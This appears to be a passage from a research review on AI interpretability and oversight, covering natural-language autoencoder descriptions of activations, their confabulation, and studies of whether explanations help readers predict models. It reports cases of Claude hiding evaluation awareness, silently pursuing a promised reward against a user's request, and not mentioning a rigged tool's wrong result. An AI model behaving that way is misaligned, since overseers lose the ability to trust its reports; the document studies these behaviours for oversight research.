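A description in plain English can still contain false details. One passage in the tests by Lek and colleagues gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identifies the subject as a person's real name, but gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Tracy Ellzell". Anthropic reports a similar error with the couplet about the carrot, where the description quotes "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt.

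Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions into claims and check each against the input. Claims about a passage's theme were true much more often than claims about details. For Claude Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle of the period that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and repeated claims.

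Lek and colleagues found higher rates of confabulation in the open-model NLAs. The second column of the table shows how often a reader given only the description correctly judged properties such as the passage's topic, tense or language.

| Model the NLA reads | Properties judged correctly | Right continuation out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
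| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be very useful for recognizing a passage even when most of its claims lack support. The last column needs caution, though, because the judge saw only the text up to the activation and could have marked a correct claim about what the model is planning as unsupported. For example, the text up to the line break in the couplet doesn't support the claim "the next line will end in rabbit."

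Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce confabulation. In Anthropic's NLAs for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training while writing quality declined steadily. In smaller open models, the rate got worse. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three of them, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by up to 11 percentage points. Writing defects, such as repetition or self-contradiction, also rose by 0.7 to 1 per description. Zhang and Turner, who trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on a fifth of Anthropic's documents, saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The rate may stay flat only in larger models or with longer training, and the three groups also used different judges.

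Lek and colleagues also found that the reward ignores some useful information. If a text is compatible with several activations, the reconstructor's best guess is their average direction, and the lowest error it can expect is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with text $z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. The text "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still cancel, so the error stays at 2 and the text earns nothing.

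The alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards text that helps the reconstructor remove it. The word "horizontal" does help with that. In Gemma-3-12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 77.8% with ordinary training to 60.8% with Flow-NLA, at similar accuracy on the reader's tests. But like the ordinary reward, the new one doesn't require claims to be true.

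### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction can be good even when false claims are common, because a description only has to identify the activation, not explain what it does. They imagine a description with two clauses, one stating that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough to identify the activation, deleting the second wouldn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

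In an extreme case of this, Zhang and Turner told Claude to write false statements for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual. Its explained variance reached 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One reason may be that Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the sentence vanished within 100 steps, presumably because it used up tokens without distinguishing one activation from another. A false claim that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor.

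Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test whether a claim's truth affects reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's words are to the activation, and that deleting true claims hurts more only because they are closer on average. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model was doing.

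Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Across 1,517 claims by the released NLA for Qwen, this noticeably worsened the reconstruction only about 2% of the time. Dingeto calls the 2% figure a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the text changed the reconstruction little, but masking the content words made it much worse, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the text's gist.

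Denamganaï tested the objection directly, using the same kind of NLA on 40 real conversations. The NLA's own description of each activation was treated as correct and compared with alternatives. The reconstructor converted the descriptions into vectors, and the test selected the one whose vector was closest to the true activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the test selected the NLA's description in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model write alternatives that changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and kept only those that a separate check confirmed had changed the meaning. With these alternatives, the test selected the original 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result came from 35 conversations and had a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 47% to 73%,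 so it is compatible with chance.

Swapping a word without deliberately falsifying a claim gave between 48% and 51%, which suggests that the reconstructor is slightly sensitive to whether claims are true. But one false claim has a tiny effect. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing 22-degree error, so the total error becomes roughly $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2}$, or 22.06 degrees. Rivals with one false claim did raise the error by 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact raised it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

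The test covers one released NLA and uses the reconstructor in place of a human overseer. Denamganaï thinks this substitution favors the NLA, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the true activation, which a human never sees. But a person could check the description against the conversation, which might settle all of these cases, since the false claims were all about what the conversation contained. Nobody has yet run this test on claims about the model's plans or intentions, and the reconstructor could do better or worse on those.

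The test is also weakened by its "true" accounts, which came from an NLA that, by Lek and colleagues' count, writes mostly unsupported claims. If the claim that Denamganaï's rewriter changed was already false, both versions were false and the reconstructor should score about 50%. If that happened in half the comparisons, the reconstructor would have been right about 70% of the time in the other half. That is better than the headline figure but still poor for an overseer who has to decide whether a specific account is true.

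The reconstructor's output may contain more information than this comparison extracts. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on that output to tell original descriptions from altered ones. It scored 0.90, while the simple comparison scored 0.53 and chance is 0.5. But the alterations didn't change the descriptions' meaning, so the result isn't yet evidence that the classifier can recognize a lie.

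Dingeto's remedy is to train the model so that a simple probe (a linear classifier on its activations) can read chosen content directly. In a small language model, an adversary who edited false descriptions to raise their reconstruction score removed about 87% of the scoring penalty for being false. The probe still ranked true claims above the false ones about 95% of the time, compared with 51% without the training. But developers have to choose the content in advance, so the method doesn't help with concepts nobody thought to look for.

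### What independent checks establish

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other methods. They don't treat a good reconstruction as proof, so the strength of their case depends on what each check can show.

One of their checks is steering, which means adding a vector to an activation and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. They edited the description of the activation at the line break in the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting "habit" and "carrots" to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. When they added it strongly enough, Claude ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. The result shows that the edited words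 correspond to a direction that affects the rhyme, but other statements in the description could still be false, and "planning" may not be the right word for what the activation does.

A second steering test avoids the worry that adding "mouse" merely makes the model write "mouse". A system prompt promised a reward for even numbers, and Claude gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones, without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice but question whether it is a belief about the reward. The added vector might work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the behaviour doesn't seem to replicate on Claude's public interface.

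Researchers can check a claim about a model's computation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. In one case, researchers asked Claude to work out a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The graph confirmed this: features for numbers ending in 91 were already active in the original problem and outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception when Claude gave its answer. The graph doesn't test that claim, which is the one an overseer would most want to settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive, because the descriptions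 mentioned deception only at the answer itself.

Training data can reveal where a behaviour came from. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the answer began. The team suspected faulty training examples and found some where someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The theme in the descriptions was therefore a useful clue to a real cause. The examples don't confirm the more specific account that the model had concluded the user was a non-native English speaker.

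The hardest claim to check is that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's response, generated a description for each, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations with users.

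The team then tried to move the measure in both directions. Steering Claude towards a representation of being tested raised it in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within noise. These results show that the descriptions respond to something in the activations that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The steering result partly answers this objection, because the team built the steering vector from a prompt that explicitly states the model is being tested. But it mainly shows that the verbalizer can report such content after someone has added it to the activations.

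The percentages also don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A transcript is counted if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes rare mentions look common. If the mentions were independent, a rate of 0.6% per description would flag 26% of transcripts. The method can also miss clear cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the 50 sampled tokens seldom came from the relevant passage.

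Šekrst and Geld point out that independent confirmation is hardest to get for hidden aims and strategic deception, the cases where NLAs are most needed. They suggest editing each clause about what an activation does and running the edited text through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that clause, and an overseer should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the difference can be used as a steering vector to test whether the model behaves as the clause implies. Single-token edits move the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, so many clauses might be marked as unverified.

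## How well do explanations let a reader predict the model?

Simulatability is how accurately a reader can predict a model from an explanation, and it depends on who the reader is. A model's weights determine everything it does, so a computer can use them to predict its behavior perfectly. People can't, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*

Accuracy means little by itself, because a reader can often predict a model without any explanation. Anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can guess how a good model will answer a question about it. Researchers therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation and compare the two. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the difference by the largest improvement that was possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

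$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation closes a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. A rise from 50% to 60% closes only a fifth. A negative score means the explanation made the reader less accurate. The measure is unstable when the reader is already accurate without help. If someone gets 97 of 100 questions right unaided, correcting one of the three errors moves the NSG from 0 to a third.

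### Altered questions

Many early studies asked readers to predict the model's output on the same input the explanation was about, but the explanation may give that output away. Counterfactual simulatability avoids this by testing readers on altered versions of the input. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model correctly, even though not all birds can fly.

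Chen and colleagues give an explanation two scores. Let $C$ be the set of altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the reader's prediction for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

Generality measures how varied the questions in $C$ are, and equals 1 minus the average similarity between two of them.

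Suppose the altered questions are whether sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly, and the model says "yes" only for sparrows. The explanation "all birds can fly" implies "yes" every time, so its precision is 1/3. One of the similarity measures that Chen and colleagues use drops common words such as "can" and measures the overlap between the remaining words. Any two of these questions then share one of their three distinct words, so generality is 2/3. The explanation "sparrows can fly" would have perfect precision but apply to hardly any questions.

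Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answering yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. Language models wrote the altered questions, and three paid workers judged what the explanation implied about each one. Precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the researchers forced the model to justify an answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations.

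Precision didn't correlate with plausibility, which is how correct and coherent people find an explanation. GPT-4, for example, answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco seldom eat pork. The reasoning is sound, but GPT-4 then answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

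The 80% figure can't be converted to an NSG because it has no baseline for predictions made without explanations. It also excludes every question for which the explanation implies no answer. These made up more than 40% of the questions on the factual task, even though the language models were meant to write questions that the explanation would settle. The question writers also worked from the explanation, so if the model's answer depends on a factor that the explanation omits, the questions will vary that factor only by accident. Such omissions are what an overseer most needs to know about.

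Open-ended text is harder to score because a reader can't predict it word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore lets the reader predict a set of possible outputs, then checks whether the pieces of information the reader inferred appear in what the model writes.

### What people gain

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human study to isolate the effect of explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and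 predicted the new ones again. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that knowing the true answer gave no advantage. A second test used altered inputs.

Across more than 2,100 responses, only two results were statistically significant. LIME, which approximates the model around one input by a weighted sum of a few features, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points from an average of 71% (an NSG of roughly 38%). A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points from 63% (an NSG of roughly 26%). But the main results contain 20 comparisons at the 5% level, so about one would look significant even if no method worked. The students' ratings of explanation quality didn't predict how much the explanations helped on altered inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) lists other disappointing results from the period,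 including one in which highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about it.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested fluent English explanations by GPT-4 with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the robot's next answer. They then saw the robot's explanation and predicted again. Hong and Roth started with 50 questions and altered each in seven ways.

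| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps a key term for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| New question by a language model (average of three) | 53% | 53% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall NSG of about 5% corresponds to some 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of the rise may come from seeing each question a second time. Still, an overseer who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate is probably worse off.

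The volunteers' written reasons help explain the small gain. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, the explanation didn't help them. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail. One reasoned that since the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police work dangerous. The study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

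### Predicting a unit inside the model

The explanations in these studies are either a model's own account of its answer or a summary of how its outputs depend on its inputs, not translations of its activations. A model could accurately describe how it answers questions even if nobody could read any of its features, so good scores on these tests are no evidence that an SAE label or an NLA description is right. A model with readable features could also give an inaccurate account of its answers.

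One way to test a translation of a model's internals is to ask people to predict those internals from it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for 767 units in nine image models. A unit here is one output channel of a layer, roughly the counterpart of a neuron. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs activates it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

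People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the example images were real photographs. They did worse with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimized to activate the unit. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a model from almost a decade earlier.

The 80% came from the easiest possible test, because the two photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with real example images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not necessarily understandable in the harder one. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) notes that an earlier, similar study had also used hand-picked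 photographs with extreme activations. Participants seem to learn what kind of image activates a unit most, but much less about the unit's ordinary behaviour, which is most of what it does.

Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time here, but some people might do better without any example images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar 174-participant experiment that included a control group who saw none. The choice of images significantly affected how often people picked correctly. That experiment also tested individual neurons, and the paper suggests repeating it with meaningful directions in activation space, which would be closer to a test of SAE features.

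Even a perfect score would show only that people know when a unit is active, not that they know what the model then does with it. Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing a dictionary with 16 million features, like the one for GPT-4, would cost $57 million. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the participants with a calculation that picks whichever photograph is more similar to its closest match among the nine strongly activating images. This makes it affordable to test many directions as well as single neurons.

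### Language models as readers

For text, researchers replaced the human reader with a language model called a simulator. In the best-known version, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. A simulator then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

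Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on four tokens, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8 and 8. The prediction is right for the first three tokens and wrong for the fourth, and the correlation is 0.58. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. The squared correlation is the share of variance that the predictions can account for after rescaling, so a description that scores 0.8 still leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. Low scores would be expected if most neurons respond to a mixture of concepts and each gets a single description.

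Later methods, such as detection scoring, give the simulator a simpler task. In detection scoring, it only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. This takes less compute and works better for features that are rarely active, but a label that is far too broad can still score well. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "indemnify" but is labeled "legal text". If half of the test texts contain the word and the other half are random, hardly any of the random ones will be legal, so the simulator will be right almost every time. Some researchers therefore add distractors, which in this case would be legal texts without the word.

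Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description. They also consider tests of how a feature affects the model's output more rigorous than tests of which texts activate it. Most automated measures still test activation, and human evaluation is less common in this field than in neighbouring ones.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations help a simulator, GPT-4, predict a model's answers. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 safety-related topics, such as power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The questions have no objectively right answer, so GPT-4 can't predict the model just by working out the truth. GPT-4 sees ten similar questions and the model's probability of answering "yes" to each, either with or without explanations. It then predicts that probability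 for a question with new details. The score is a KL divergence, so lower is better.

| What GPT-4 receives | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| + for each, a similar question with a clearly different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| + the model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| + the words the model attended to most | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| + the words that mattered most by a gradient-based measure | 0.10 | 0.09 |

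No method reliably improved on the ten examples alone. On one topic, situational awareness, Vicuna's own reasoning raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

GPT-4, the simulator, can use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues showed this by replacing the language model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when they described in words which details mattered, and to 0.16 when they supplied the formula's weights. But the two language models in the benchmark were small even for 2023, and perhaps not very good at explaining their own behavior.

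### Do a model's own explanations help?

Mayne and colleagues ran a larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differ in no more than about two details, such as a patient's age. The tested model answers the first case and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Both cases come from real data, or from a standard set of scenarios for the moral dilemmas, so the differences between them don't depend on what the explanation mentions.

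Explanations raised average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models.

In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that with equal numbers, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who consulted several readers in such a case would get no warning, because they would all agree on the wrong prediction.

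An explanation can also improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict three open models' answers to 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models' step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's own answers, and an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain from Llama's reasoning therefore seems to come from help with the task.

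One example shows how this happens. An explanation from Llama or one of the other models includes the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini, which would otherwise have predicted a founding date for the Eastern office, now correctly predicts that the model will give no answer. This information about the passage would help it predict any careful reader's answer.

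Mayne and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each model's explanations with those that other models wrote for the same answers. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other models were stronger, so some of the gain must come from information that the model has about itself. That part of the gain is what matters for oversight, and it is smaller than the headline NSG.

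The form of the explanation mattered more than its style. In the study of Wikipedia questions, naming the sentence that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word added almost nothing. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

ConSim (2025) is closer to what an overseer needs than most of these tests, because its explanations come from inside the model and the simulator has to predict the model's output. The model is a text classifier, such as one that names a person's profession from their biography. An SAE or a similar method extracts concepts from the classifier's activations. The simulator learns which concepts count for or against each profession, sees 20 texts with the classifier's answers, and predicts the answers for 20 more.

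Poché, Jourdan and colleagues critiqued this test, which some of them had helped create, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They replicated its ranking of methods, with SAEs at the top. But a simulator given only a task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

The simulator's score of 0.7 is higher than it should be. The classifier is wrong on half of the texts by design, so a simulator that always gives the true answer scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably both models confuse the same things, such as surgeons with physicians.

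Adding explanations then produced small gains that were statistically significant for most of the simulators, though one, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern. The content of the concepts also seemed to matter little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE used words like "D.D.S." and "teeth" to describe a concept in favour of "dentist", while a cruder method produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept against "dentist", yet both methods scored 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

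Because simulators might solve the task themselves, ConSim includes a version that replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this version with an explanation that only names the class, so that "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. It gives the simulator the profession behind each label, so the simulator can again solve the task itself. Real explanations that contain words like "dentistry" leak the same information to a lesser degree.

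The concepts may add little information that the simulator lacks, which would explain the small gains, or the simulator may ignore useful concepts because classifying the text directly is easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second reason but can't rule out the first. Explanations helped most with finely graded emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator had more trouble classifying the texts by itself. All their simulators had 15 billion parameters or fewer and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

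Subtracting a baseline, as NSG does, removes the credit a simulator gets for solving the task itself. But the simulator may still ignore the explanation, so a good explanation can get a low NSG. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases that the model gets wrong, choosing tasks the simulator can't easily solve, and always including the explanation that only names the class.

### Simulators compared with people

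Three of the studies compared simulators with people directly, and their results differ. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as NSG but uses chance agreement as the baseline, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human workers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50). On choosing between replies, the values were 0.30 and 0.27, but the workers agreed with each other so little on this task that matching them shows little.

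In the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, the simulator's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. If both answers were equally common, that is a kappa of about 0.2. The instructions may explain why the studies differ. Chen's workers had passed an exam and had to judge what an explanation logically implies, while the volunteers in 2026 were free to guess what the robot would say.

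Explanations also helped simulators much more than people. They raised accuracy by about 15 points for a strong simulator and about 30 for a weaker one, compared with 2 points for people. The simulators could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often, and their averages include explanations from two additional models. Still, a simulator's gain of 15 points doesn't guarantee that people will gain nearly as much.

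Testing explanations on GPT-4 can also miss some that help people. Mills and colleagues had ten people spend 40 hours each predicting how models would answer a sample of the ALMANACS questions. GPT-4 predicted the answers better than the people did on almost every topic. Explanations didn't reliably help either the people or GPT-4 overall, but on hiring decisions some explanations helped the people and not GPT-4, which was already accurate without them.

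A simulator's score also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to use an explanation. The ten people spent a total of 400 hours on 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt, because each prompt contained ten worked examples. GPT-4 reads the same material in seconds. It also benefited most from the explanation that listed the formula's numerical weights, while many people would probably prefer the description in words. A developer who tuned explanations to raise a simulator's score could make them harder for people to use.

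## What does a translation cost in new concepts, working time and computing?

An explanation requires less of a reader who already has the concepts it uses. Nobody has yet quantified this part of compositional description length, but economists have a model of a similar problem that is simple enough to calculate.

### Readers with few words

In the model of Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, a salesman meets clients and describes their problems to an engineer. Each of them can learn only a limited number of words, so a word often has to cover several problems. The engineer must then work out which of these the client has. If word $k$ comes up with probability $p_k$ and covers $n_k$ problems, the average cost of the code is

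$$D = \sum_k p_k\, d(n_k)$$

where $d(n)$ is the cost of searching through $n$ possibilities. The cheapest code has precise words for frequent problems and broad words for rare ones.

Suppose a tool reports which of four things a model is representing: a bug, a medical risk, an upset user or a suspected test. The auditor knows only two words and has to check every possibility that a word covers. For an auditor of coding tasks, 70% of reports concern bugs and 10% concern each of the others. The best code uses one word for bugs and the other for everything else, which takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 checks per report on average. An auditor of medical advice, for whom 70% of reports concern medical risks and 10% concern each of the others, also needs 1.6 checks on average, but with a code that uses one word for medical risks and the other for everything else.

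If the two auditors want to take on each other's cases, they can share a code. Bugs and medical risks now each make up 40% of the reports. The best shared code puts two possibilities under each word and takes 2 checks per report, 25% more than before. They could instead keep separate codes and pay a translator. If a fifth of each auditor's reports come from the other's field, separate codes take 1.84 checks per report, 0.16 fewer than the shared code. The translator is worth hiring only if the fee per report is less than the cost of 0.16 checks.

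In Crémer and colleagues' model, sharing a code is best when imprecise words do little harm or cooperation brings large gains. A translator is better when precision matters more, and if imprecision does great harm, the groups may do best not to cooperate. Partly overlapping codes are never best, because anyone who deals with both groups has to fill part of a limited vocabulary with words that only one group uses. The researchers admit that this last result is too strong for real organizations.

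The model fits oversight in some respects. People can learn only a limited number of feature labels, and an interpretability specialist who reports to a regulator acts as a translator. But the model minimizes the average number of checks, so the coding auditor has no separate word for a suspected test. If each check on a suspected test counted ten times because the stakes are higher, the best code would give suspected tests their own word and group bugs with the remaining cases. The auditor would then need 2.8 checks per report instead of 1.6.

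The model also assumes that everyone knows all the possible problems, that the salesman describes them honestly, and that the engineer always finds the right one eventually. But an overseer may never have heard of the concept an AI model is using, and NLA verbalizers confabulate.

### Concepts without a word

Two groups can use the same word for different concepts. Crémer and colleagues describe how two US Air Force jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing everyone on board. One of several causes was that "aircraft" included helicopters for the Air Force but not for the Army.

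Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, see a similar danger in giving human names to a model's concepts. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. The name suggests that the model's concept is the same as ours. A new word would remind researchers that the model's concept probably differs from ours in ways they haven't yet discovered.

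They argue more generally that people and models divide up the world differently, so understanding a model requires new words. A good word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to be useful in many situations. It also combines with ordinary language, so someone can ask for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to use a longer description in existing words instead of a new word, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. Suppose a description takes 50 words, which someone reads in 12 seconds, and learning a new word takes half an hour. The new word then saves time overall only after about 150 uses. By this count, an important concept that comes up twice a year wouldn't deserve a word, which is the same problem as with the suspected test.

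Hewitt and colleagues argue that models with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what those models do. They are replying to others who expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. They also concede that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and that people can learn only concepts within reach of what they already know.

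Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it at the input. In one experiment, they made a word for the model's own idea of a good answer. They had Google's Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The word therefore revealed something about Gemma's preferences, but the effect was modest, with the two kinds of answer scoring an average of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

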